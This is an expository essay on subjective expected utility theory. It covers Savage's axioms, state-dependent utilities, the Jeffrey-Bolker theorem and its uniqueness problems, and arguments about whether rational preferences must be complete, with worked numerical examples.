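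Let the utility be 0.9 for a six-egg omelette with a saucer to wash, 0.75 for a five-egg omelette with a good egg wasted, and 0.7 for a five-egg omelette with a saucer to wash. If p is the probability that the sixth egg is good, the expected utilities are

Bowl: p

Throw away: 0.75p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.05p

Saucer: 0.9p + 0.7(1 − p) = 0.7 + 0.2p.

The cook should use the saucer if p is between 0.4 and 0.875. He can perform all three acts in this calculation, but we found the utilities by asking him about acts he cannot perform. We can't delete those acts and keep the proof. Savage's method requires expected utility to hold first for all acts with finitely many consequences, and *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) notes that the method is not feasible if some of these acts are missing.

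P7 extends the result to acts with infinitely many consequences, which we can't treat as finite lotteries. It does so by comparing an act with each consequence of another act. The theorem then implies that utility is bounded, as stated in *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015), which reviews Savage's theorem before turning to physics. This excludes acts such as a gamble that yields a utility of 2 with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛ and so on, whose expected utility would be the infinite sum 1 + 1 + 1 + …

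### Utilities that vary with the state

The probabilities in Savage's theorem are unique only if we assume that each consequence has the same utility in every state. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane drew attention to this in 1990. Suppose that two states each have a probability of 0.5. If we multiply all utilities by 0.625 in the first state and by 2.5 in the second, we can change the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2 without changing any preference. Here is the calculation for an act whose original utilities are 8 and 4:

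| | First state | Second state | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities and utilities | 0.5 × 8 = 4 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 6 |
| New probabilities and utilities | 0.8 × 5 = 4 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 6 |

Each state contributes as much as before, because 0.8 × 0.625 and 0.2 × 2.5 both equal 0.5. The same is true of every other act, so we could not determine from any preference which description is correct. Savage's theory requires infinitely many states, but we can divide them into two equally likely events and rescale the utilities within each.

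For example, a patient thinks her operation will fail with a probability of 0.8, and any prize would be worth four times as much to her if the operation succeeded. She finds a bet on failure exactly as good as a bet on success for the same prize, because the higher probability of failure makes up for the lower value of the prize. Savage's method therefore assigns failure a probability of 0.5, which predicts her choices correctly but isn't her degree of belief.

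Her preferences satisfy P3, because she ranks prizes in the same order whether the operation fails or succeeds. They also satisfy P4, because the operation's outcome changes the value of every prize by the same proportion. A richer domain would not help, since both descriptions agree about every act. A constant act guarantees the same *consequence* in every state, but we can infer her beliefs from her bets only if that consequence is also equally valuable in every state. We could describe the prizes more finely, for instance as "$100 after a successful operation", but a constant act would then have to yield that prize even if the operation failed, which is impossible.

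### How much of the structure can we drop?

To divide an event into exact halves, Savage uses the union of an infinite list of events. The events must therefore form a σ-algebra, which is a Boolean algebra that contains the union of any such list. Gaifman and Liu report that Savage thought this requirement peculiar in a theory of finitely additive probability but saw no way to avoid it.

Gaifman and Liu's own proof avoids it by stopping each division after finitely many steps and keeping the leftover. Dividing the parts again gives a tree with 2, 4, 8 and more parts, and a leftover at each branching. They show that we can make the total leftover as small as we like, and then add it to one of the parts. The parts need not be equally likely, but any r + 1 of them are at least as likely as any r. For example, four parts could have probabilities of 0.24, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.26. Savage had already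 proved that if we can make such divisions with any number of parts, only one probability function can fit the ranking.

*Dividing a cake for the irrationally entitled* (2025) uses a similar generalisation of Savage's theorem, in which fineness and tightness are enough on an ordinary Boolean algebra. In this version, an event may have no part with exactly half its probability, but it has parts that come as close to half as we like.

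The events can then be put in a numbered list, as the states can. Gaifman and Liu start with a finite set of states and keep splitting them, so that each split satisfies one more of P6's requirements. The construction works if a probability function matches the agent's original ranking of events, so it works for the cook with his two states but not for the agent with the five horses. They can also ensure that no event has a probability of exactly ½. P6 therefore doesn't require anything like a fair coin on its own, but it does when combined with a σ-algebra.

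Gaifman and Liu also replace the constant acts with just two, one better than the other. Let the worse one be the status quo, with a utility of 0, and let the better one have a utility of 1. The cook can get a six-egg omelette only if the sixth egg is good, which we suppose has a probability of 0.8. We ask him to compare two acts:

- a six-egg omelette if the egg is good, and otherwise the status quo
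- the better constant prize on some part of the event that the egg is good, and otherwise the status quo.

If he is indifferent when that part has probability 0.6, the utility u of the omelette satisfies 0.8u = 0.6, so u = 0.75. He never has to imagine making the omelette with a rotten egg.

The domain is also much smaller. For the two states in the table, splicing the cook's three options gives nine acts. If we add two constant acts with new prizes that have nothing to do with eggs, splicing gives 25. Under Savage's assumption, the same eight consequences would give 64. The cook still can't perform some of the 25, such as breaking the egg into the bowl if it is good and throwing it away if it is rotten, but he could perform that one if he knew the state in advance. The method doesn't help with the patient, because it assumes that each of the two constant prizes has the same value in every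 state.

Gaifman and Liu's result about constant acts covers only acts with finitely many consequences, which they think are all that a theory of decision needs. Savage had considered a similar restriction. He noted that if we round the length of a human life to the nearest microsecond, there are only finitely many possible lengths. But he rejected this argument because he thought it would also show that applied mathematics never needs infinite sets. Gaifman and Liu reply that Savage's theory is meant as a philosophical foundation for probability, so we cannot treat it merely as mathematics.

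### When a better act is no better

The restriction to finitely many consequences has another advantage. Stinchcombe (1997) explains in *Countably Additive Subjective Probabilities* that finitely additive probabilities can make an agent indifferent between two acts when one is better in every state. They can also expose her to money pumps. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* (Shuo Li, 2026), which reports joint work with Jingni Yang, argues that such indifference is unavoidable if the domain contains every possible act.

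We can illustrate the argument with Wakker's fractions by numbering the states and comparing two acts. One yields $10 in every state, and the other yields $10 plus $1/n in the nth state, so the second is better in every state. Suppose utility equals dollars, up to some limit. The first hundred states have a total probability of zero, so the extra money there adds nothing to expected utility. In all other states the extra is at most 1/101 of a dollar, so the second act's expected utility is higher by at most 1/101. If we set aside the first million states instead, the difference is at most about one millionth, and setting aside more states makes this bound as small as we like. The difference must therefore be zero, so the agent is indifferent.

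The same argument works whenever we can split a non-null event into a numbered list of null parts and pay an extra $1/n on part n. Utility need not equal money, as long as more money is always better and we start from an amount where a small enough gain in money brings only a small gain in utility. The argument needs infinitely many different payments, because with finitely many, at least one extra payment would fall on a non-null event and raise the expected utility.

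If the states fit in a numbered list, a suitable split always exists, because Savage's axioms make each single state null. For larger sets of states, the proof also assumes the axiom of constructibility, a principle of set theory that rules out certain very large infinite sets. *Savage Without Monotonicity*, a 2026 paper about the same problem, stresses that the result is conditional. Its abstract lists five assumptions or restrictions that would block it, concerning additivity, dominance, acts, consequences and states.

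Two of these are easy to apply. If we allow only acts with finitely many consequences, as Gaifman and Liu do, the act with the extra payments is not in the domain. If there are only finitely many consequences, we cannot keep making the improvements smaller. Limiting the agent to finitely many states would also work, but it would violate P6.

We could instead add an axiom that requires the agent to strictly prefer one act to another if it is better throughout a non-null event and no worse elsewhere. But if there are countably many states and the domain contains all acts, no preferences over money satisfy both this axiom and Savage's seven. We would have to weaken one of Savage's axioms, such as P2 or P4, which would give us a different theory of choice.

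The result shows that a worse act can tie with a better one in expected utility, but not that it can ever rank higher. An agent could break every such tie in favour of the better act without going against expected utility, although her strict preferences would no longer match it exactly. Shuo Li says that the ties involve no cyclic preferences and are not themselves a money pump. The post's target is a claim from debates about AI safety, that maximising expected utility protects agents against choosing dominated options. The ties are a counterexample to that claim for Savage's full domain, but they do not arise in choices with finitely many consequences.

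The remaining option is to require countable additivity, meaning that probabilities must also add up over infinite lists of non-overlapping events. A list of null parts then always makes a null event, so the split is impossible. But this requirement conflicts with Savage's decision to count every set of states as an event. If the states fit in a numbered list, each one is null, so their probabilities would add up to zero instead of 1. For larger sets of states, Wakker notes that countable additivity is still impossible if we accept the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers.

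A theorist who wants countable additivity must therefore leave some sets of states without a probability. Savage's proof allows this because it works on any σ-algebra, and Wakker credits Kenneth Arrow with an elegant version of the theorem that takes this approach. Yuanshan Li argues in *Are nonmeasurable sets significant for epistemology?* (2025) that it is harmless to leave out the sets that standard probability theory omits. His example is a lamp that may blink depending on where a spinner stops. Assigning probabilities only to quarters of the circle and their combinations would be a real loss, because we would miss the fact that the lamp blinks when the spinner stops in a particular eighth. But the sets that the standard theory omits are so irregular that we cannot construct one or check whether the spinner has landed in it, so we could never test whether the lamp depends on one.

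## What does the Jeffrey-Bolker theorem require instead?

Richard Jeffrey's theory, from *The Logic of Decision* (1965), has no constant acts because it treats acts, states and consequences alike as propositions. The agent ranks propositions by how much she would welcome the news that they are true. *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (Bolker, 1967) gives axioms under which such a ranking has a representation.

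### Ranking propositions

We can think of a proposition as a set of possible worlds, namely those in which it is true. An act is simply a proposition that the agent can make true, such as "she takes an umbrella". The desirability of a proposition, which is Jeffrey's version of utility, is an average over the ways it could be true. If A₁, …, Aₙ are incompatible propositions that together cover every way for A to be true, then

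U(A) = Σ P(Aᵢ | A) · U(Aᵢ),

where P(Aᵢ | A) is the probability of Aᵢ given A.

One of Savage's examples of a consequence is a refreshing swim with friends. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, objects that the value of a swim depends on what might come of it. The swimmer may get cramp, and may then drown. Suppose that swimming has a desirability of 10 without cramp and −20 with it, and that the probability of cramp is 0.1 if she swims. The swim then has a desirability of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7. The figure of −20 is also an average. It could combine a 0.01 chance of drowning, with desirability −1,010, and a 0.99 chance of a painful swim back, with desirability −10. We can keep dividing outcomes in this way indefinitely, because no proposition has to serve as a final consequence.

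The probabilities in the formula are conditional on the proposition we are evaluating, so an act can affect how likely the results are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a smoker who is deciding whether to quit. In Savage's theory, her lifespan can't be a state, because it depends on what she does. We would have to use something else, such as how her body tends to react to smoke. In Jeffrey's theory, we can use her probabilities for a long life if she smokes and if she quits.

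### The axioms

The domain is a Boolean algebra of propositions without the contradiction. Bolker's theorem has two axioms about the algebra:

- **Atomlessness:** every proposition in the domain divides into strictly stronger ones that are also in the domain.
- **Completeness of the algebra:** the algebra contains the disjunction of any set of its members, even an infinite one.

Four axioms are about preferences:

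- **Ordering:** the ranking is complete and transitive.
- **Averaging:** let A and B be incompatible. If A ≻ B, then "A or B" is strictly between them. If A ∼ B, then "A or B" is exactly as good as each.
- **Impartiality:** let A and B be incompatible and equally good, and let C be incompatible with both but not equally good. If "A or C" ∼ "B or C", then "A or D" ∼ "B or D" for every D that is incompatible with A and B.
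- **Continuity:** suppose that B ≻ A ≻ C and that a sequence of ever weaker propositions has A as its disjunction, or a sequence of ever stronger ones has A as its conjunction. Then from some point on, every proposition in the sequence is also between B and C.

If an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms, there are a probability function P and a desirability function U such that U obeys the formula above and A ≽ B exactly when U(A) ≥ U(B).

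The two axioms about the algebra are structural. An agent with a small algebra can rank its members by desirability, so neither axiom follows from the existence of a representation. Joyce classifies completeness of preferences as structural too. Fishburn adds that the agent must strictly prefer something to something else, which is the counterpart of Savage's P5. The other axioms follow from the representation that Bolker derives, in which every proposition in the domain has positive probability and probabilities are countably additive.

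The Jeffrey-Bolker theorem requires averaging instead of independence. If a traveller prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam, she should rank the news that she is going to one or the other above the news that she is going to Amsterdam and below the news that she is going to Cardiff. Broome points out that this is much weaker than independence, which applies to mixtures with any weights we choose. The weights in a disjunction come from the agent's own beliefs.

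Averaging also excludes propositions with zero probability. If A ≻ B and B had zero probability, "A or B" would be exactly as good as A, contrary to the axiom. This is one reason to leave out the contradiction. To anyone who objects that some other propositions have zero probability, Bolker replies that we can leave those out as well. Jeffrey published a version in 1978 that keeps them and ranks each one equal to the proposition that is certain to be true.

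### Testing for equal probability

Impartiality is harder to understand than averaging. Suppose the traveller's employer will send her to one of four cities:

| City | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiff | 0.2 | 1 |
| Bangkok | 0.1 | 0 |
| Dublin | 0.3 | 0 |
| Amsterdam | 0.4 | −1 |

She finds Bangkok and Dublin equally good, and we want to infer from her preferences whether she also finds them equally probable. We can join each of them to Cardiff and ask which news she would rather hear. "Bangkok or Cardiff" has a desirability of 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67, and "Dublin or Cardiff" has one of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. She prefers the news that mentions Bangkok because Bangkok is less probable than Dublin and therefore leaves a better chance of Cardiff. If we join them to Amsterdam instead, her preference reverses. "Bangkok or Amsterdam" has a desirability of −0.8 and "Dublin or Amsterdam"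 one of about −0.57, because she now wants the alternative to Amsterdam to be as probable as possible.

If Bangkok and Dublin were equally probable, she would be indifferent in both comparisons. Impartiality requires the test to have the same result whichever third proposition we use, so if joining Cardiff leaves her indifferent, joining Amsterdam must too. The axiom therefore has the same role as Savage's P4, which ensures that a comparison of two events doesn't depend on the prizes.

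Jeffrey justified impartiality by the plausibility of the result, and did not claim that the axiom is obvious. "The axiom is there because we need it", he wrote. Broome finds it unsatisfactory that we have to explain the axiom by using the averaging of desirabilities that it is supposed to help us derive. He thinks P4 has the same defect, since we also have to assume that bets are worth their expected utility to see why it tests for equal probability.

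The test works only if there is a suitable third proposition. Suppose an agent finds "heads" and "tails" equally good. We can't test them directly because no possible proposition is incompatible with both. If she has also entered a raffle, we can divide each proposition by whether she wins. We compare "heads and she loses" with "tails and she loses" by joining each to "heads and she wins", which is better than either. We then compare the two winning propositions by joining each to "heads and she loses". If both tests produce ties, heads and tails are equally probable. We could not run either test if the domain contained only "heads", "tails" and their disjunction.

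### Why four cities are not enough

A small algebra causes a more serious problem than missing tests, because an agent can then satisfy all the axioms about preferences without having a representation. Suppose the traveller ranks only the four cities and their disjunctions, which makes fifteen propositions. She is still indifferent between Bangkok and Dublin, but she prefers "Bangkok or Cardiff" to "Dublin or Cardiff" and "Bangkok or Amsterdam" to "Dublin or Amsterdam". The first preference requires Bangkok to be less probable than Dublin and the second requires it to be more probable, so no probabilities fit both.

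To complete her ranking, we temporarily give Amsterdam a probability of 0.4 and each other city 0.2, and rank all fifteen propositions by desirability. Bangkok and Dublin then tie when we join each of them to Cardiff, to Amsterdam, or to "Cardiff or Amsterdam". We break these three ties in favour of Bangkok and change nothing else. The ranking is complete and transitive, and it satisfies averaging because we changed no strict preference. It also satisfies impartiality, because that axiom applies only when some third proposition produces a tie, and now none does. Continuity holds trivially because the algebra is finite.

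She could not have these preferences in Bolker's domain. An atomless algebra lets us divide "Dublin" into stronger propositions, for example by the result of a spinner that she doesn't care about. The smaller the part of "Dublin" we join to Cardiff, the better the disjunction is, since Cardiff becomes more likely. The disjunction is worse than "Bangkok or Cardiff" if we use all of "Dublin" and better if we use almost none of it, so by continuity some part makes the two equally good. Impartiality then requires this part to tie with Bangkok when we join each to Amsterdam. Because Dublin is better than Amsterdam, averaging implies that adding the rest of "Dublin" improves the disjunction. So "Dublin or Amsterdam" has to be better than "Bangkok or Amsterdam", but she prefers the opposite.

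Impartiality applies only to exact ties, so the domain must be rich enough to contain them. We met the same difficulty with de Finetti's axioms and the five horses, where a short list of conditions was enough only after we divided the states.

In 1978, Zoltan Domotor found conditions that are both necessary and sufficient for a representation on a finite algebra. The main one, projectivity, concerns lists of propositions of any length. Fishburn explains it in terms of the numbers it is meant to produce. Consider the sum

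Σ P(Aᵢ)P(Bᵢ)P(Cᵢ)P(Dᵢ) · [U(Bᵢ) − U(Aᵢ)] · [U(Dᵢ) − U(Cᵢ)].

If a sum is zero and no term before the last is negative, the last term cannot be positive. Domotor's condition imposes this pattern on preferences. Like Scott's cancellation scheme, it substitutes for a rich domain, and the two are equally hard to defend as requirements of rationality. Fishburn thinks Domotor's condition has little intuitive appeal, though it reveals the mathematical structure of the theory.

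Domotor's theorem also establishes much less about how far preferences determine the probabilities and utilities. In a domain with only "success", "failure" and their disjunction, an agent who prefers success to failure must rank the disjunction between them. That ranking is consistent with any probability of success strictly between 0 and 1.

### Two sets of numbers for one ranking

Even on a complete atomless algebra, the probabilities may not be unique. Suppose a patient cares only about whether her operation succeeds, so that every way for it to succeed is equally good and every way for it to fail is equally bad. These two descriptions fit her preferences equally well:

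| | Probability | Desirability | Alternative probability | Alternative desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.833 |
| Failure | 0.5 | −1 | 0.4 | −1.25 |

The product of probability and desirability is 0.5 for success and −0.5 for failure in both descriptions. We get the alternative numbers by multiplying the probability of each proposition A by 1 + 0.2U(A) and dividing its desirability by the same amount. This also works for disjunctions. For example, the proposition that the operation fails, or succeeds while a fair coin lands heads, has a desirability of (0.25 − 0.5)/0.75, or about −0.333, in the original description and (0.25 − 0.5)/0.7, or about −0.357, in the alternative. The order of propositions never changes, because U/(1 + 0.2U) increases with U over the values in this example.

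We could replace 0.2 with any number c between −1 and 1. The probability of success is then 0.5 + 0.5c, which can be anything between 0 and 1. If c is 0.98, success has a probability of 0.99 and failure has a desirability of −50. The patient's ranking of propositions is the same whether she thinks the operation could go either way or is almost certain that it will succeed and dreads failure.

The general rule, which Bolker proved, allows these changes and no others:

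P′(A) = P(A) · (cU(A) + d)

U′(A) = (aU(A) + b) / (cU(A) + d)

The constants must satisfy three conditions. The value of ad − bc must be positive to preserve the order of propositions. The value of cU(A) + d must be positive for every A in the domain to keep probabilities positive, and it must equal 1 when A is the proposition that is certain to be true, so that its probability remains 1. In the patient's case, a and d are 1, b is 0 and c is 0.2.

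The rule multiplies the probabilities of equally good propositions by the same factor, so it never changes their ratio. If Dublin and Bangkok are equally good, and Dublin is three times as probable as Bangkok in one representation, it is three times as probable in all of them. These ratios are what the impartiality test can measure, since it compares only equally good propositions. The patient's preferences don't determine the probability of success because success and failure are not equally good.

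In Savage's theory, we could compare the probabilities an agent gives to two events by offering her bets on them. Jeffrey's theory includes such bets only if she believes that someone might offer them, and even then each possible result of a bet keeps the probability she actually gives it. Broome says that Bolker and Jeffrey both attribute the weaker uniqueness of their theorem to this restriction, because other theories use preferences over more prospects as data.

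### When the probabilities are unique

The extra freedom disappears if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit. If c is positive, cU(A) + d is negative for a sufficiently bad proposition, and if c is negative, it is negative for a sufficiently good one. So c must be zero. Then d is 1, the probabilities are unique, and U′ = aU + b, as in the other theorems.

Unlike Savage's theorem, Bolker's allows unbounded desirabilities. To construct a gamble with infinite expected utility, we have to choose the probabilities of its prizes, which Jeffrey's theory doesn't let us do. Suppose there are incompatible propositions with desirabilities of 2, 4, 8 and so on. If their probabilities are 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on, they contribute 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which sums to 1. The infinite gamble in the last section gave prizes with these values higher probabilities, but Jeffrey's theory doesn't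 require the domain to contain that gamble.

The preferences of an agent with unbounded desirabilities are hard to describe. If desirabilities have no limit in one direction only, we can always rescale them so that they do. For example, if they are 1, 2, 3 and so on, replacing each number n with n/(n + 1) gives 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, which never reach 1. An agent whose desirabilities have no limit in either direction has no best or worst prospect, but neither do some agents with bounded desirabilities. Broome says that Jeffrey gave an exact condition for unbounded preferences, but finds it "intuitively opaque". We therefore can't easily defend this condition as a demand of rationality, or check whether someone satisfies it.

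### Adding beliefs or conditionals

James Joyce's remedy is to ask the agent about her beliefs as well as her preferences. If the patient judges success and failure equally probable, c must be zero and only the original description fits. In general, Joyce adds axioms for ranking propositions by probability, such as those Villegas proposed in 1964. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these axioms and Bolker's together make probabilities unique and desirabilities unique up to the choice of zero and unit. The agent's probability ranking must also be consistent with her preferences. For example, if the impartiality test shows that Bangkok and Dublin are equally probable, she must also judge them equally probable.

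Joyce doesn't see this as repairing a defect in the theorem. He thinks we should not expect reasonable conditions on preferences to reveal exact beliefs, and that Savage gets unique probabilities only by imposing conditions that are too strong. But his approach won't satisfy someone who wants to define belief in terms of preference, because it takes comparative belief as given.

Richard Bradley keeps preference as the only basic attitude and enlarges the domain instead. Bradley (1998), in *A representation theorem for a decision theory with conditionals*, proved a theorem for preferences over sentences that include conditionals, such as "if it rains, the trip is off". Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, develops the approach and derives unique probabilities, with desirability unique up to a linear transformation. In this theory, the prospect "if X then A, and if not X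 then B" has the desirability

P(X) · U(X and A) + P(not X) · U(not X and B).

For example, a conditional can serve as a lottery between success and failure if it says that the operation succeeds if a fair coin lands heads and fails if it lands tails. The patient doesn't care how the coin lands, so heads has a probability of 0.5 in both descriptions. In the original description, the conditional has a desirability of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, the same as the proposition that is certain to be true. In the alternative, its desirability is 0.5 × 0.833 + 0.5 × (−1.25), or about −0.21, while the certain proposition still has a desirability of 0. If the patient finds the conditional and the certain proposition equally good, we can reject the alternative.

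Bradley's domain therefore brings back something like Savage's acts, which he says we can regard as conditionals of this kind, but it leaves out the contradictory ones. In his algebra, "if the sixth egg is rotten, the omelette contains six good eggs, including the sixth" is equivalent to a contradiction, and the agent doesn't rank contradictions. The prospect about the coin and the operation stays in because each of its parts is possible, even though the patient knows the coin doesn't influence the surgeon.

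Bradley also wants the probability of "if X then A" to equal the probability of A given X. David Lewis and others proved that this is impossible, except in trivial cases, if conditionals belong to a Boolean algebra and have ordinary probabilities. Many philosophers therefore rejected the equation, but Bradley keeps it and denies that the logic of conditionals is Boolean. As a result, only factual propositions are sure to obey the ordinary laws of probability in his theory.

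### Only possible propositions, but infinitely many

The main gain from Jeffrey's change of domain is that the agent never has to rank anything she believes to be impossible. Savage's cook has three options and two states, which combine in six ways. These six combinations generate 63 propositions, excluding the contradiction, compared with Savage's 36 acts. The cook has to rank more prospects, but each of the 63 could be true, and none requires a good omelette from a rotten egg.

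The change also lets us describe consequences as finely as we like. In Jeffrey's theory, "she gets $100 after a successful operation" is just another proposition, and no constant act has to yield that prize when the operation fails. In Broome's similar example about causes, Savage's domain may contain a gamble that yields fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads, and to rank it, the agent has to imagine that coins can control the weather. Jeffrey thought his theory's main advantage was that it avoids such gambles.

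Atomlessness is a demanding assumption. The cook's 63 propositions are not enough for Bolker's theorem, because each of the six basic possibilities must divide into stronger propositions without end. The usual defence, as with Savage's P6, is that we can always divide a proposition further by the results of coin tosses. This shows that the propositions exist, but not that anyone has preferences about all of them. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, argues that people have too little time and skill to form attitudes to every contingency, and that trying would be undesirable. He still builds on Bolker's and Joyce's theorems, but treats the classical theory as correct only for agents without these limits.

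Another problem with treating acts as propositions is that the agent must have probabilities for what she will do. Suppose the bread distributor prefers ordering 800 loaves to ordering 700. By averaging, "he orders 800 or 700" must be strictly worse than "he orders 800", so he must give some probability to ordering 700. But if the choice is his and he prefers 800, it is unclear why he isn't certain that he will order 800. Fishburn raises this problem and thinks the theory suggests that agents choose at random to some extent. He doesn't object to that in itself. His main complaint about Bolker's and Jeffrey's theories is that it is difficult to separate the decisions from everything else.

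A ranking of news can also differ from a ranking of choices. Broome discusses a prisoners' dilemma between twins who think alike:

| | Twin acts nicely | Twin acts nastily |
|---|---|---|
| Act nicely | 5 | 0 |
| Act nastily | 7 | 1 |

The numbers are the payoffs to the twin who is deciding. Acting nastily gives her a higher payoff whatever the other twin does. But suppose she thinks it 90% likely that the other twin will do the same as she does. Acting nicely then has a desirability of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and acting nastily has 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. The news that she acts nicely is better because it is evidence that her twin does too, although her act has no influence on what her twin does. Broome accepts that this may be a good objection to Jeffrey's theory as a guide to decisions. He defends the theory as a theory of value, since it would be better for her if she acted nicely.

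Some writers on AI have recently defended the Jeffrey-Bolker framework for agents that are part of the world they reason about. Such an agent needs to consider propositions about its own acts and beliefs, which Savage's states exclude, and it should not have to rank things it regards as impossible. These writers separate the framework from the rule for choosing, so an agent can use Jeffrey's propositions and probabilities and still choose by the causal effects of its acts, as Joyce recommends. That would resolve the twin example, but it would not answer Fishburn's question about the distributor. The framework treats the probability of "he orders 800" like the probability of rain, and nothing in the algebra marks the order as something the distributor controls.

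## Must an expected-utility maximiser have complete preferences?

The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker all assume that the agent ranks every pair of prospects in an infinite domain. Whether she could maximise expected utility without ranking every pair depends on what we mean by "maximise".

### Two readings of "maximise"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the usual definition, on which an expected-utility maximiser weakly prefers A to B if and only if EU(A) ≥ EU(B). Any two real numbers can be compared, so the agent's preferences must be complete. Someone who has no ranking of a career as a dancer against a career as a doctor therefore cannot satisfy this definition.

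Wedgwood's *Must rational intentions maximize utility?* defines an expected-utility maximiser as an agent who prefers A to B *only if* A has the higher expected utility, and is indifferent between them *only if* their expected utilities are equal. An agent who neither prefers one option to the other nor is indifferent between them meets both conditions trivially.

Suppose the bread distributor gives rain a probability of 0.58, so that 800, 700 and 900 loaves have expected utilities of 21.10, 21.00 and 20.99. He prefers 800 to 700 and 700 to 900, but he has never compared 800 with 900. The preferences he has agree with expected utility, so he maximises it on Wedgwood's definition but not on the usual one. He also violates transitivity, which requires him to prefer 800 to 900. Wedgwood counts transitivity among the axioms that maximisation entails, but Wedgwood's definition entails only that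 the distributor neither prefers 900 to 800 nor is indifferent between them.

We can also apply "maximise" to choices instead of preferences. An agent then maximises if she never chooses an option when another available option has a higher expected utility. The distributor does this by ordering 800 loaves, whatever he thinks of the other two orders.

Suppes lists completeness as a rationality axiom, which fits the two-way definition. Joyce and Wedgwood class it as structural, relying on weaker definitions. The dispute also depends on what utilities are. Wedgwood distinguishes a realist view, on which the strength of a preference is a psychological fact, from a formalist view, on which utilities only redescribe a ranking. On the realist view, an agent with few preferences may still have exact utilities, although no representation theorem could reveal them. Gaps in her ranking matter much more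 on the formalist view, because she then has a unique utility function only if her ranking determines one.

### Why completeness seems doubtful

In 1962 Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory, in a passage quoted in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023). Aumann thought that several of the axioms described real life inaccurately, but that completeness was also hard to accept as a standard for rational people. He asked whether rationality demands definite comparisons between all lotteries, even when there are only a few basic prizes.

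Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves had doubts about completeness. They conceded that a theory without it was possible and would lead to a many-dimensional kind of utility, but they found such a theory more complicated and less satisfactory (Gorno and Rivello 2020, *A Maximum Theorem for Incomplete Preferences*).

The most influential argument against completeness is the small-improvement argument, which Ronald de Sousa published in 1974. Suppose a student has no preference between a career as a dancer and a career as a doctor. She would prefer a slightly better-paid dancing career to the original one, but would still have no preference between it and medicine. If she were indifferent between the original dancing career and medicine, transitivity would require her to prefer the better-paid dancing career to medicine. She is therefore not indifferent between the original two careers, and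 does not rank them at all. Nothing in her attitudes seems irrational, so proponents conclude that rationality does not require completeness. Fishburn's example of the allocations of $950, $955 and $1,080 has the same form.

The student has thought about all three careers, but Wedgwood gives a separate argument about prospects that an agent hasn't thought about. To have a preference, an agent must represent two prospects in her mind, which takes at least some minimal mental effort. Her mental resources are finite, so she can't have infinitely many preferences, and rationality can't require the impossible. Wedgwood finds it less objectionable to require an ideally rational agent to rank all the prospects she has considered.

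One could reply that people have infinitely many preferences as dispositions, since they would form a preference between any two options if asked. But Wedgwood doubts that dispositions have to meet the same standards as actual attitudes. It is not clearly irrational to be disposed to give a proposition a probability of 0.7 and also disposed to give its negation 0.4, provided one never does both at once. So treating preferences as dispositions makes completeness easier to satisfy but makes transitivity and the other axioms harder to defend.

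The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory reports that many philosophers think rationality forbids conflicting preferences but doesn't require an agent to have a preference about every pair of options. Most decision theorists therefore require only that her preferences be coherently extendible, meaning that the missing ones could be filled in without violating the other requirements of rationality.

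### Does every choice reveal a ranking?

A common defence of completeness is that people can't avoid choosing. If the student has to take one of the two careers, she will take one, whether or not she feels able to compare them. On the revealed preference theory popular among economists, preferences just represent choices, so completeness is automatic. The usual reply is that choosing an option doesn't require preferring it, since the student could toss a coin without judging that either career is at least as good as the other.

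Preferences can be incomplete even if they are facts about behaviour. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2021), in *Consequences of comparability*, consider the view that someone prefers x to y if and only if she is disposed to choose x when offered both. The student may have no settled disposition to choose dancing over medicine, or medicine over dancing. If she were indifferent, she should be disposed to choose the better-paid dancing career over medicine, and she may not be.

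Gorno and Rivello describe a similar pattern in shopping. When two goods cost the same, Ann sometimes buys one unit of good 1 and sometimes one unit of good 2. If her preferences are complete, she must be indifferent between these purchases. So when the price of good 2 rises by half and her money buys less of it, she should always buy good 1, because she prefers more of a good to less. If her preferences are incomplete, she may still sometimes buy good 2. Completeness therefore affects what we can predict, and choices can be evidence against it.

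Peter Hammond gave a more elaborate argument from choice in 1988. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, published a summary of it, written by a language model, that Hammond described as very good. Hammond considers decision trees, which are branching sequences of choices and chance events that end in consequences. A decision rule picks out the acceptable options at every choice point, and there is always at least one. He assumes three things about the rule:

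- **Consequentialism:** if two trees make the same consequences achievable, acceptable behaviour leads to the same consequences in both.
- **Consistency:** what is acceptable at a choice point depends only on the part of the tree that still lies ahead.
- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule applies to every finite tree with consequences in the given domain.

A rule meets these conditions exactly when it maximises a family of complete, transitive rankings that satisfy independence and a weak version of Savage's P2. If we add a continuity condition, the rule maximises expected utility.

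The student's choice of career shows how these assumptions exclude gaps. Suppose she must either accept the better-paid dancing career or go on to a second choice, between medicine and the original dancing career. If she were choosing among all three at once, she would find the better-paid dancing career and medicine acceptable, but not the original dancing career. Consequentialism therefore requires that acceptable behaviour in the decision tree can lead her to medicine but never to the original dancing career. She can reach medicine only by going on to the second choice. Since she finds medicine and the original dancing career both acceptable when they are the only options, consistency requires her to find both acceptable there too. Acceptable behaviour could then lead her to the original dancing career, which contradicts consequentialism.

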